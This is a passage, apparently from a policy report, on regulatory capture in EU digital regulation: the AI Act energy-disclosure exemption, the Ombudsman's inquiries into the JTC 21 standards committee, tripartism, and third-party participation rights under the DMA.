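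Article 53 of the Act requires model providers to include energy consumption in their technical documentation. A provider that doesn't know the figure can base it on the computing resources it used, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency*. The Code's documentation form also includes energy figures, but a provider may leave them out if it lacks "critical information" from the company that supplied its computing power or hardware. The Green Software Foundation, a non-profit that promotes greener software, calls this exemption a loophole.

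Many providers rent computing power, so they may never see an electricity bill for training, but they know roughly how many chips they used and for how long. For example, 10,000 chips that each draw one kilowatt, including cooling, use 14.4 million kilowatt-hours in 60 days. Lagodinsky's argument is strong because the Act already allows an estimate when data are missing, which leaves little reason for an exemption.

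The estimate may depend on suppliers, because a provider may not know how much power the chips drew under its workload or how much the data centre used for cooling. A defender of the exemption could raise this point, but it seems a better reason to accept a rough estimate than to accept no estimate at all.

In October 2025 Lagodinsky complained to the Ombudsman that the exemption violated the Act's binding text and made the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Commission had already told him that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it to match the Act. He had also suggested that the Commission approve the Code through an implementing act, so that the Code would apply uniformly across the EU. But approving it without first removing the exemption would extend the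 problem to companies that had not signed.

The Commission's position has a practical justification. Hundreds of organisations commented on the Code, and companies decided whether to sign a particular text. If officials could rewrite individual measures afterwards, neither group would know what it had agreed to. But the chairs finished their work in July 2025, so if the Commission judges only the Code as a whole, no one is responsible for correcting individual measures. A measure that falls short of the Act can then stay in the Code because the other 39 are good enough.

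The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. She asked the Commission to respond to the concern about energy data and to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the Code. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* adds that she also asked how the Commission would decide whether to approve the Code through an implementing act. These questions concern the Commission's powers and its reading of the law, and the answers would not reveal who had asked for the exemption during the drafting.

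The European Ombudsman's notice closing the inquiry, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (8 October 2026), supports Lagodinsky's goal of better data but does not change the Code. Only the EU courts can give a binding answer on whether the exemption contradicts the Act.

The Commission has been consulting companies on how to measure the energy use of general-purpose models. According to Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU*, the results will contribute to a measurement framework and possibly an energy label for AI. The consultation also covers providers' component and service suppliers, some of which hold the information providers say they lack. A common method could make the exemption mostly unnecessary, but the method would still depend on suppliers sharing their figures.

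### Secrecy in the standards committee

The third complaint is the best documented publicly. Corporate Europe Observatory filed it on 16 July 2025, arguing that the Commission had not made JTC 21's work transparent, inclusive and accountable. The complaint concerns harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems, which will carry more legal weight than the Code.

JTC 21 normally shares its working documents only with the bodies that take part in the work. When members use meeting information that is not in the official minutes, they may not reveal other participants' identity or affiliation without consent. Even the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates to keep the public informed, states that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers who want details to their national standards body.

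Before it complained to the Ombudsman, Corporate Europe Observatory had raised the lack of public minutes and membership lists with the Commission. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission called transparency a key principle of standard-setting. It said that members of JTC 21 received the minutes and the list of participants, but that data protection and copyright prevented wider publication.

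In May 2025 the group formally requested the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, along with agendas and minutes from one of the working groups. The Commission replied in August that the department responsible held no such documents. It later told the Ombudsman that CEN and CENELEC keep the committee's documents on an internal platform that a limited number of officials can use. The platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

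That is a serious weakness in the Commission's oversight. An official who hears an engineer call a safety test impractical needs to know whether the engineer works for a company that would have to run it. Officials who attend the meetings probably know many of the regular participants, but outsiders have no way to check who employs them.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to adopt rules like those for its own expert groups, which advise it on policy. It asked for experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents to be public, and for consultants to disclose their clients. The Commission replied that members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said that applying this requirement to JTC 21 would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of technical knowledge it needs.

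This is a good objection to banning conflicts of interest, but not to disclosing them. A list of employers would let everyone see who took part without excluding anyone. The Commission's only objection to disclosure in that part of its reply was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Their copyright policy covers the sale of standards, so publishing drafts could cost them money, but it is hard to see how naming members' employers would.

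### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory told the Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". When the Ombudsman asked for figures, the Commission said it had no official statistics but cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

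The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, and much may depend on how each side classifies consultants. A hypothetical committee of 100 might have 45 company employees, 10 self-employed consultants and 45 people from universities, public bodies and campaign groups. Industry would then have 45% of the members if the consultants counted as independent, and 55% if they counted as industry because companies hire them. Requiring consultants to name their clients, as Corporate Europe Observatory demands, would help settle which description is fairer.

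The survey may also have missed people, because members of the inclusiveness group and others who care about balance were probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about diversity than an engineer who attends one technical meeting a month. The results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform, so the public cannot check how many members answered or how the group sorted them.

As with the DMA workshops, even a perfect headcount would not show who has the most influence. A company can pay several engineers to draft text and attend every meeting, so a minority of members could write most of a standard. Although the survey is good evidence against the claim that almost everyone on the committee comes from industry, it does little to rule out that a few companies have the most influence.

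The committee's leadership is some evidence for the Commission's side. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on standards for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade union confederation chairs the inclusiveness group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS, an environmental coalition, mostly follows the work without joining technical discussions. Smaller firms are also part of industry, but they may oppose requirements that only large companies can afford to meet.

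The Commission also argued that companies should have a central role because writing standards requires technical expertise and companies are their main users. That is reasonable, although many people affected by high-risk AI, such as students and people in court proceedings, will never use a standard. The Ombudsman had pointed out in her opening letter that these standards involve "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

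### What the two court rulings require

Both sides relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish dispute over building materials, the Court treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law even though a private body had written it. It also referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that standard-setting must follow the same principles of openness and accountability as other EU law-making.

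The judgment was awkward for the Commission because it had told the group in January 2025 that it was not responsible for the content standards bodies produced "or the way in which they produce it". The Ombudsman found this position difficult to reconcile with the case law. MLex's *EU Commission says it's not responsible for drafting AI law standards* reported the Commission's position after her inquiry had begun.

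In its reply of February 2026, the Commission said the quotation was incomplete because the Commission had also mentioned its power to review finished standards and decide whether to endorse them. It now accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, but insisted that the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content. It said it could not interfere with the technical choices as long as a standard followed the procedure and met the law's requirements.

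The Commission gave some convincing evidence that it monitored the standards work. Seven officials were registered as non-voting observers on JTC 21, and five of them came from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is applied. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. The Commission also refused to accept an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system, because "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act. This refusal makes it unlikely that the Commission simply approved whatever the standards bodies offered.

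In the other judgment, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits wanted free copies of harmonised standards, and the Court ruled that the public interest in access to the law overrode the standards bodies' commercial interests. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that AI standards, and the process that produces them, must therefore be open too.

The Commission read the judgment more narrowly. A standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and the Commission had not yet cited any for the AI Act. It argued that drafts, minutes and agendas are not law, so the ruling gave nobody a right to see them. It added that releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, so it had to refuse access unless there was an overriding public interest in disclosure.

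The Ombudsman gave her own reading of the judgment in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She noted that the Court had required disclosure of finished and approved standards but had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. This weakens the arguments of both the campaigners and the Commission, because the judgment neither establishes a right to minutes nor rules out that a public interest could justify releasing them.

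Timing matters because a finished standard is much harder to change. Before the final vote, national standards bodies run a public enquiry where people can comment on the completed draft. Commenters can object to a lenient test, but cannot see which alternatives the committee rejected or who opposed them. Once the Commission has cited a standard, member states and the European Parliament can formally object to it, but campaign groups cannot.

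### The decision of November 2026

The Ombudsman decided the standards case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to involve civil society more. She also found that standards go through a meaningful review of their substance before the Commission approves them.

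That last finding is the most relevant to capture, because a thorough review could catch a standard that served companies at the public's expense. The Commission said it would check whether each final standard gives the level of protection the Act requires and is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but it had so far tried these criteria only on drafts. A review of the text may also miss companies' influence if the law allows several tests and the committee chose the one they preferred.

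The summary of her decision does not settle who dominates JTC 21, but she accepted part of the campaigners' case on secrecy. She stressed that transparency is important when designing any measures that will play a key role in applying EU law. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced her request. She also suggested ways the Commission could encourage the standards bodies to open up their procedures.

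The Commission doesn't have to follow these suggestions, and CEN and CENELEC are outside the Ombudsman's mandate. But she had told the Commission from the start that she would publish its reply to her questions. The reply is now public, and it shows that the Commission has no record of who the committee's members work for, though it cites a survey as evidence that the committee is balanced.

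## Proposals for balancing participation

Several proposals would give consumer groups a seat at meetings, a right to an answer or the money to hire an engineer. The Ombudsman can press the Commission to be more open, but she can't provide any of these. The proposals address different ways capture can happen, and few have had much testing.

### Tripartism as a game

The best-known design is tripartism, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite developed in the early 1990s in response to a dilemma. Regulation often works better when officials and companies cooperate, because officials can overlook trivial breaches and companies can find cheaper ways to meet the law's aims. But cooperation needs discretion and long relationships, which make capture easier. Narrow rules and frequent staff changes reduce that risk but also discourage cooperation.

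*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes letting regulators keep their discretion but adding a public interest group to oversee them. The group would see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court.

They explain the idea with a game that the political scientist John Scholz devised about a factory that emits sulphur. The firm can comply with the spirit of the rules or evade them, and the agency can enforce them flexibly or strictly. The table gives the sulphur removed and the firm's costs per year.

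| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

In any single year, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency removes 25 more tons by being strict, regardless of what the other does. If both follow these incentives, the agency removes 75 tons and the firm pays $3 million. Both would be better off with 100 tons removed at a cost of $2 million.

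The agency and the firm can avoid this because they deal with each other year after year. The agency stays flexible as long as the firm complies and becomes strict if the firm evades. Evasion then saves the firm $1 million in the first year but costs it an extra $1 million in every strict year that follows, so a firm that cares about the future will comply.

Capture removes the threat of strict enforcement. Suppose officials value cutting 25 tons of sulphur at $1 million. Strict enforcement against an evading firm would cut 25 more tons but cost the firm $2 million. Officials who give a dollar of the firm's costs more than half the weight of a dollar of pollution cuts will stay flexible, so the firm can evade safely. It saves $1 million a year, while the public loses 50 tons of sulphur cuts, worth $2 million.

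If lenient enforcement is worth $1 million a year to a firm, and winning over the agency's officials takes $600,000 of lobbying a year, capture is profitable. If a public interest group can also sue, the firm has to win over the group as well, because either one can bring about strict enforcement. If the group costs as much to win over as the agency, the total rises to $1.2 million and capture is no longer profitable. Each further group adds another $600,000 to the cost, but the firm's gain stays the same.

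Some sympathy for the firm can be useful. Officials who consider its costs have less reason to demand an extra 25 tons when it already complies, which would cost it another $2 million. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture", although Carpenter and Moss would not count it as capture because society as a whole gains. In this example, the same amount of sympathy also makes officials tolerate evasion. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore rely on training and professional norms to encourage officials to be reasonable with firms that comply and strict with those that don't.

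The cost of winning over many groups may not deter the largest platforms. If a lenient reading of one duty were worth €500 million a year to a gatekeeper, and each organisation cost €1 million to win over, the gatekeeper could afford to win over every consumer group in Brussels. Deterrence would then depend on at least one group being impossible to buy. Ayres and Braithwaite think such groups exist, and ask what company would be foolish enough to try to bribe Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner.

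### When the third party fails

A company can also capture the watchdog. The App Association's reliance on Apple's money shows how this could happen.

Ayres and Braithwaite rely on competition to prevent this. In their simplest version, one group holds the seat, but other groups can compete for it, and the group's members can vote out a representative who has grown too close to the firm. This works only if all the members, not just their representative, learn about the deals.

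The group can have private interests. The book suggests that car rental firms could be good watchdogs for rules on car quality, and flour millers for wheat prices. By that reasoning, a rival search engine could be the third party in a dispute over Google's search data. It would know the subject well but would have little reason to object to a deal that helped it but harmed users.

Somebody also has to choose the group, which again raises the ordoliberal objection that these organisations are unelected. Ayres and Braithwaite's earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991), describes two possible solutions. Political parties could say in their election programmes which groups they would choose and on what conditions. Alternatively, every citizen could receive a voucher for public money to give to a group, and the groups with the most vouchers would get the seats. Either method would be too elaborate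 for a dispute as narrow as one about smartwatch notifications.

A group can also be too hostile. It may attack a compliant company because a public fight brings in donations. Scholz studied workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found it less effective where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints per worker, and poor enforcement could itself lead to more complaints.

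Ayres and Braithwaite argue that exclusion causes much of this hostility. A group that cannot see the negotiations cannot tell an honest company from a cheating one, so its safest course is to attack both. If they are right, participants in the AI Act's second code, who could read minutes of the first meetings, should have been easier to work with than participants in the first code, who had no minutes. This is worth checking through interviews.

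There is little direct evidence that tripartism prevents capture. The 1991 article calls its argument "purely theoretical". By the time the book was published, most Australian states had adopted a similar arrangement for workplace safety, which let elected union representatives accompany inspectors, read their reports and pursue enforcement if the inspectors did not. The US Environmental Protection Agency had tried negotiating standards with the affected groups. Observers generally preferred this to fighting over the rules in court, but some criticised it as closed to outsiders.

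*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take the influence of interest groups seriously enough, and that giving these groups regulatory powers is unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare.

Ayres and Braithwaite's design also suits the DMA better than the Code. They intended it for applying laws that legislators had already settled, which describes the private talks between Apple and the Commission fairly well. They thought a single group was too narrow a basis for writing rules. Drafting the Code was closer to rule-making, and it affected authors, child protection groups and safety researchers in different ways.

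### Bruegel's model for a three-way dialogue

*A model for a participative approach to digital competition regulation* (2023), by the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, applies a similar idea to the DMA but doesn't give outsiders the right to sue. Bruegel published it before the Commission had designated any gatekeepers.

In the model, the regulated firm decides how to comply, stakeholders try to influence that decision, and the regulator mediates, monitors and enforces. Stakeholders would propose their own solutions from the start. In earlier competition cases, such as those about Google's plan to remove tracking cookies and Amazon's treatment of sellers, they could only comment on what the company had already offered.

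The dialogue would follow four rules:

1. The firm and the stakeholders get the same opportunities and speaking time. After a private meeting or call, the regulator publishes at least the participants' names and affiliations, the time, summary minutes and any non-confidential documents.
2. Both sides must propose concrete solutions and support them with evidence, which the regulator puts online.
3. The regulator considers every proposal equally and publishes a reasoned decision, with guidance where the law is unclear.
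4. The firm proposes measures that follow the guidance. If it wants to make them legally binding, stakeholders comment first, and the regulator then accepts the measures or works with the firm to improve them.

The third rule is meant to deter the quiet deal that Budzinski and Mendelsohn feared. A regulator could still accept a weak solution, but it would have to explain publicly why it rejected the better ones.

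Bruegel also proposes a way to compare solutions and tests it on a real dispute. In December 2021, the Dutch competition authority ordered Apple to let dating apps use other payment systems. Apple complied but charged a 27% commission on those payments instead of its usual 30%. On a €10 subscription, a developer who switched would pay Apple €2.70 instead of €3, but would also have to pay the other payment company. If that company charged 30 cents or more, the developer would save nothing. According to Bruegel, no dating app in the Netherlands used the option.

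The regulator would first identify the duty's aim, which in Bruegel's example is to let payment companies compete on price and quality. It would then ask whether the restriction is necessary. Apple might argue that commissions pay for investment in the App Store, and that the alternatives, such as a more expensive iPhone or a charge on all developers, would burden more people. Bruegel accepts this argument in its example. Finally, the regulator would ask whether the restriction is proportionate. A fee that leaves developers no better off than before would fail this test. Apple would then have to propose another, because the regulator has no power to set the price itself.

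This is more structured than an open-ended conversation, but the result depends heavily on the first step, defining the duty's aim. If the duty were meant to let developers escape Apple's commission altogether, even a small fee could fail. A company that persuades officials to define the aim narrowly has therefore largely settled the result before anyone looks at the numbers. The last test is also easy to pass. A fee that brought the developer's total cost to 29% would pass, although few developers would rebuild their payment pages to save 10 cents on a €10 sale.

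Article 26 of the DMA allows the Commission to ask independent experts or national authorities to check what companies and stakeholders submit, and Bruegel suggests that it do so. Anyone else could check the published documents and send comments. Bruegel also suggests that the Commission publish statistics on its meetings.

The model's own text acknowledges two weaknesses. More dialogue gives companies more opportunities to flood officials with documents, as Wagner described, and transparency does little about staff who move between the regulator and industry. The suggested remedies are more funding for regulators, market-rate salaries, and expert staff recruited from the civil service instead of industry. Recruiting such experts from the civil service may be hard, because many engineers who understand a phone's operating system learned about it while working for a company that makes one.

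The Commission already publishes workshop recordings and participant lists online, which meets part of Bruegel's proposal. The private meetings, where the stakes are higher, still fall far short of Bruegel's first rule.

### A legal right to be heard

Bruegel's rules would depend on the Commission's willingness to follow them. *Participation of third parties in the public enforcement* (Cseres and de Korte, 2025) focuses more on rights that third parties could insist on. It describes third parties under the DMA as "passive informants". Under Article 27, anyone can tell the Commission or a national authority about a gatekeeper's conduct, but neither has to act on the information. Third parties can comment at certain stages, such as when the Commission publishes a draft specification. The Commission may also consult them before finding that a gatekeeper has broken the law, but it doesn't have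 to.

Third parties have more rights in a merger case than under the DMA. Customers, suppliers, competitors and consumer associations that can show a "sufficient interest" are entitled to be heard if they apply. In cases about cartels and abuse of dominance, a formal complainant can ask to see the documents behind the Commission's plan to reject its complaint. The DMA borrows much from competition law, but it gives third parties no right to make a formal complaint, receive a reasoned decision, see key documents or attend a hearing.

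Several members of the European Parliament proposed a right of complaint for consumer, business and civil society organisations, and others proposed a right to be heard for anyone with a sufficient interest. The final law contains neither right.

A duty to give reasons works against capture by inaction. Without one, an official persuaded by a gatekeeper can drop a complaint without leaving a record. A written refusal can be criticised and perhaps challenged in court. Cseres and de Korte note that complaints helped to start some of the Commission's major competition cases, including Microsoft and Google Shopping. This is good evidence that complainants help officials find breaches, but weaker evidence that formal rights keep officials independent.

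The main objection is delay. Suppose the Commission received 100 formal complaints a year and each took an official ten working days to answer. The 1,000 days of work would occupy about five of the roughly 80 officials in the DMA unit full-time. Gatekeepers also benefit from slow cases, and associations they fund could use the same rights.

Cseres and de Korte accept that the DMA has to work quickly and suggest that an independent Hearing Officer, a post that has existed in EU competition cases since 1982, decide which submissions deserve formal status. The Commission would have to give reasons only when it rejects those submissions. Organisations that are sufficiently representative and act in the public interest could receive special status. They also cite law professor Giorgio Monti's suggestion that officials ask privacy and security experts whether third parties' feedback is biased.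 That could help in disputes such as the one over iPhone notifications, where Apple and its rivals both have reasons to exaggerate.

A filter would keep the number of formal cases manageable, but it would make recognition as a "representative" group more valuable and therefore more contested. The Hearing Officer would have to check who funds an association as well as whom it claims to represent.

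The Commission could also replace some of its separate conversations with joint discussions, where gatekeepers, business users, consumer groups and officials would work on general guidelines, which the DMA allows the Commission to adopt. A guideline for all gatekeepers leaves less room for a private bargain with one of them, and under EU case law the Commission cannot depart from its own guidelines without giving good reasons.

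The closest example so far is the joint guidance on how the DMA fits with EU data protection law. The European Commission's staff document reports more than 130 responses to the draft, from gatekeepers, small firms, civil society groups and individual users. But that was a written consultation, and a discussion would be harder to organise because gatekeepers would withhold trade secrets, some businesses would be afraid to contradict a company they depend on, and business users often disagree about what they want.

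### What the 2026 review decided

The Commission's review of the DMA in April 2026 gave it a chance to adopt some of these ideas. Respondents to its consultation had asked for better access to case files and binding deadlines for non-compliance cases. They also complained that third parties had no structured channel for reporting breaches or contributing to proceedings. Gatekeepers and their allies wanted a hearing officer too, along with oral hearings, but they wanted these to strengthen their own rights of defence.

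The European Commission rejected both sides' proposals. It saw no reason to change the procedure for specifications or non-compliance cases, which it said balanced speed, the gatekeepers' right to be heard and the protection of third parties' confidential information. It also pointed to its open-door policy, but that does not address the complaint that people who give feedback seldom find out what happened to it.

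The European Commission conceded more on transparency in its report to Parliament and the member states. It saw room to share "more relevant information" with third parties about its ongoing talks with gatekeepers and the resulting changes. It will also consider amending the DMA's implementing regulation, which sets out procedural details. Such an amendment could in principle improve access to documents without amending the DMA itself, but the Commission did not promise this.

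The timing of the Commission's disclosures matters a great deal. A watchmaker that learns in June that Apple changed a feature in May can still use the change. But it can rebut a false claim about battery life only if it hears the claim while officials are still deciding whether to believe it.

Respondents also suggested ways to check gatekeepers' claims without holding more meetings, including compulsory independent audits, tests with published results and clear performance indicators. These would make officials less dependent on what the companies tell them. The European Commission plans to make its compliance report template more specific about indicators, but it did not commit to audits or tests of every measure.

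### Disclosure, balance and open records

Some changes would need no new law. Asking speakers to disclose their interests takes little effort and makes it harder for a company to present its allies as independent. The Commission already asks speakers at the DMA workshops about ties to gatekeepers, but a yes-or-no answer can mislead. European Digital Rights, which criticises Apple despite having received a little of its money, would have to answer the same as The App Association. It would be better to ask what share of an organisation's income comes from gatekeepers. The Commission could refuse a seat the following year to anyone who gave a false answer.

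Rules on composition are meant to change who takes part, which disclosure does not do. When the Commission sets up an expert group, its rules require officials to aim for a balance of expertise and interests, as far as possible, and to publish the members' names, the agendas and the minutes. Similar rules for DMA workshops, codes of practice and standards committees would make it harder for one side to fill most of the seats.

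These rules require someone to sort people into categories, and the dispute about JTC 21 shows how much can depend on whether consultants count as independent. Strict quotas could also exclude people with rare knowledge. If only 20 engineers in Europe have tested the largest AI models and 15 of them work for model providers, a committee that limits industry to a third of its seats will lose some of them. The organisers could let those engineers explain the facts and answer questions, but leave the decision to a balanced group. The Code's drafting partly followed this approach. Independent chairs made the decisions, but other participants could not hear what the providers told the chairs.

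Publishing minutes and drafts would have helped with that. It also saves small organisations a lot of work. *Tripartism* gives an example from the early 1980s, when the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations could sit on only about 50 standards committees at a time. For some of the others, it declined a seat "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes, so that it could join later if consumers' interests were at risk. The members of those committees knew that the federation was reading their papers. A European consumer group cannot do this if it has to join a committee before it can see the papers.

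Openness also has drawbacks. Engineers may be less frank about a product's failures if their words will be public, and negotiators find it harder to change their minds after taking a position in public. *Tripartism* accepts confidential meetings between some of the parties as long as everyone can later discuss the outcomes openly. By that standard, the AI Office could have defended its separate workshops for model providers if it had circulated the promised minutes before the next draft.

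### Paying for participation

These rights are of little use to groups that cannot afford to exercise them. Olson's theory predicts that consumers will not pay enough for their own representation, which is an argument for public funding.

The EU already gives yearly grants for standards work, including €1.37 million to ANEC, the consumer body, and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation. If a specialist costs €120,000 a year including overheads, the trade unions' grant pays for three. ANEC's would pay for 11, but ANEC also has to follow standards for products such as toys and household appliances. At the same rate, the €8.2 million that five gatekeepers paid outside lobby firms in 2023 would pay for about 68 specialists.

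Both bodies are active in JTC 21, but it is unclear whether they have changed the text of a standard, because the drafts are not public.

Public funding can create a new dependence. A watchdog group that relies on the Commission for most of its income may hesitate to accuse it of being too lenient. Multi-year grants, or grants from a separate body, would reduce this problem. Citizens' vouchers would too, although well-known groups would probably collect most of them.

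Sharing specialists could also save money. Proposals for enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal content and other risks on online platforms, include a pool of outside experts from universities and civil society whom officials could call on. A similar pool for the DMA or the Code could assess a disputed technical claim once, so that small organisations would not each have to find their own engineer. The experts would need to declare their ties to industry, since many AI researchers have worked for or received money from a model provider.

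### More seats or more staff?

A sceptic could argue that the money would be better spent hiring staff at the regulator. At €120,000 per person, the two grants would pay for 14 specialists, a large addition to a DMA unit of about 80. They could see confidential documents, test a phone themselves and start work without anyone having to decide whom they represent. A regulator that can check a company's claims itself also relies less on the company's rivals to do so.

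The argument for hiring more staff is strong where regulators lack information, but weaker where officials know enough and would rather avoid a fight. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that regulators often cooperate with firms simply because conflict is unpleasant, even when it would serve the public. A new engineer may see at once that a company's excuse is poor, but the unit may still prefer to settle. An outside group can embarrass the unit for settling, which an employee can't easily do. Hiring also does little about cultural capture if the recruits come from the industry and hope to return to it.

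Giving groups seats in the negotiations may not change much on its own, as Reporters Without Borders concluded when it left the Code's drafting. Ayres and Braithwaite anticipated this problem. They wanted groups to work mainly through negotiation and go to court only as a last resort, but they thought officials and companies would take a group seriously only if it could sue.

Third parties have some of this power under the DMA because they can sue in national courts. But Cseres and de Korte note that the EU rules that help victims of cartels obtain evidence and calculate their losses do not cover breaches of the DMA. Germany changed its competition law in 2023 to fill part of the gap, so a developer's chances may depend on where it sues. The AI Act gives third parties less power. Article 89 lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about the model's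 provider, but gives no such right to authors or civil society groups.
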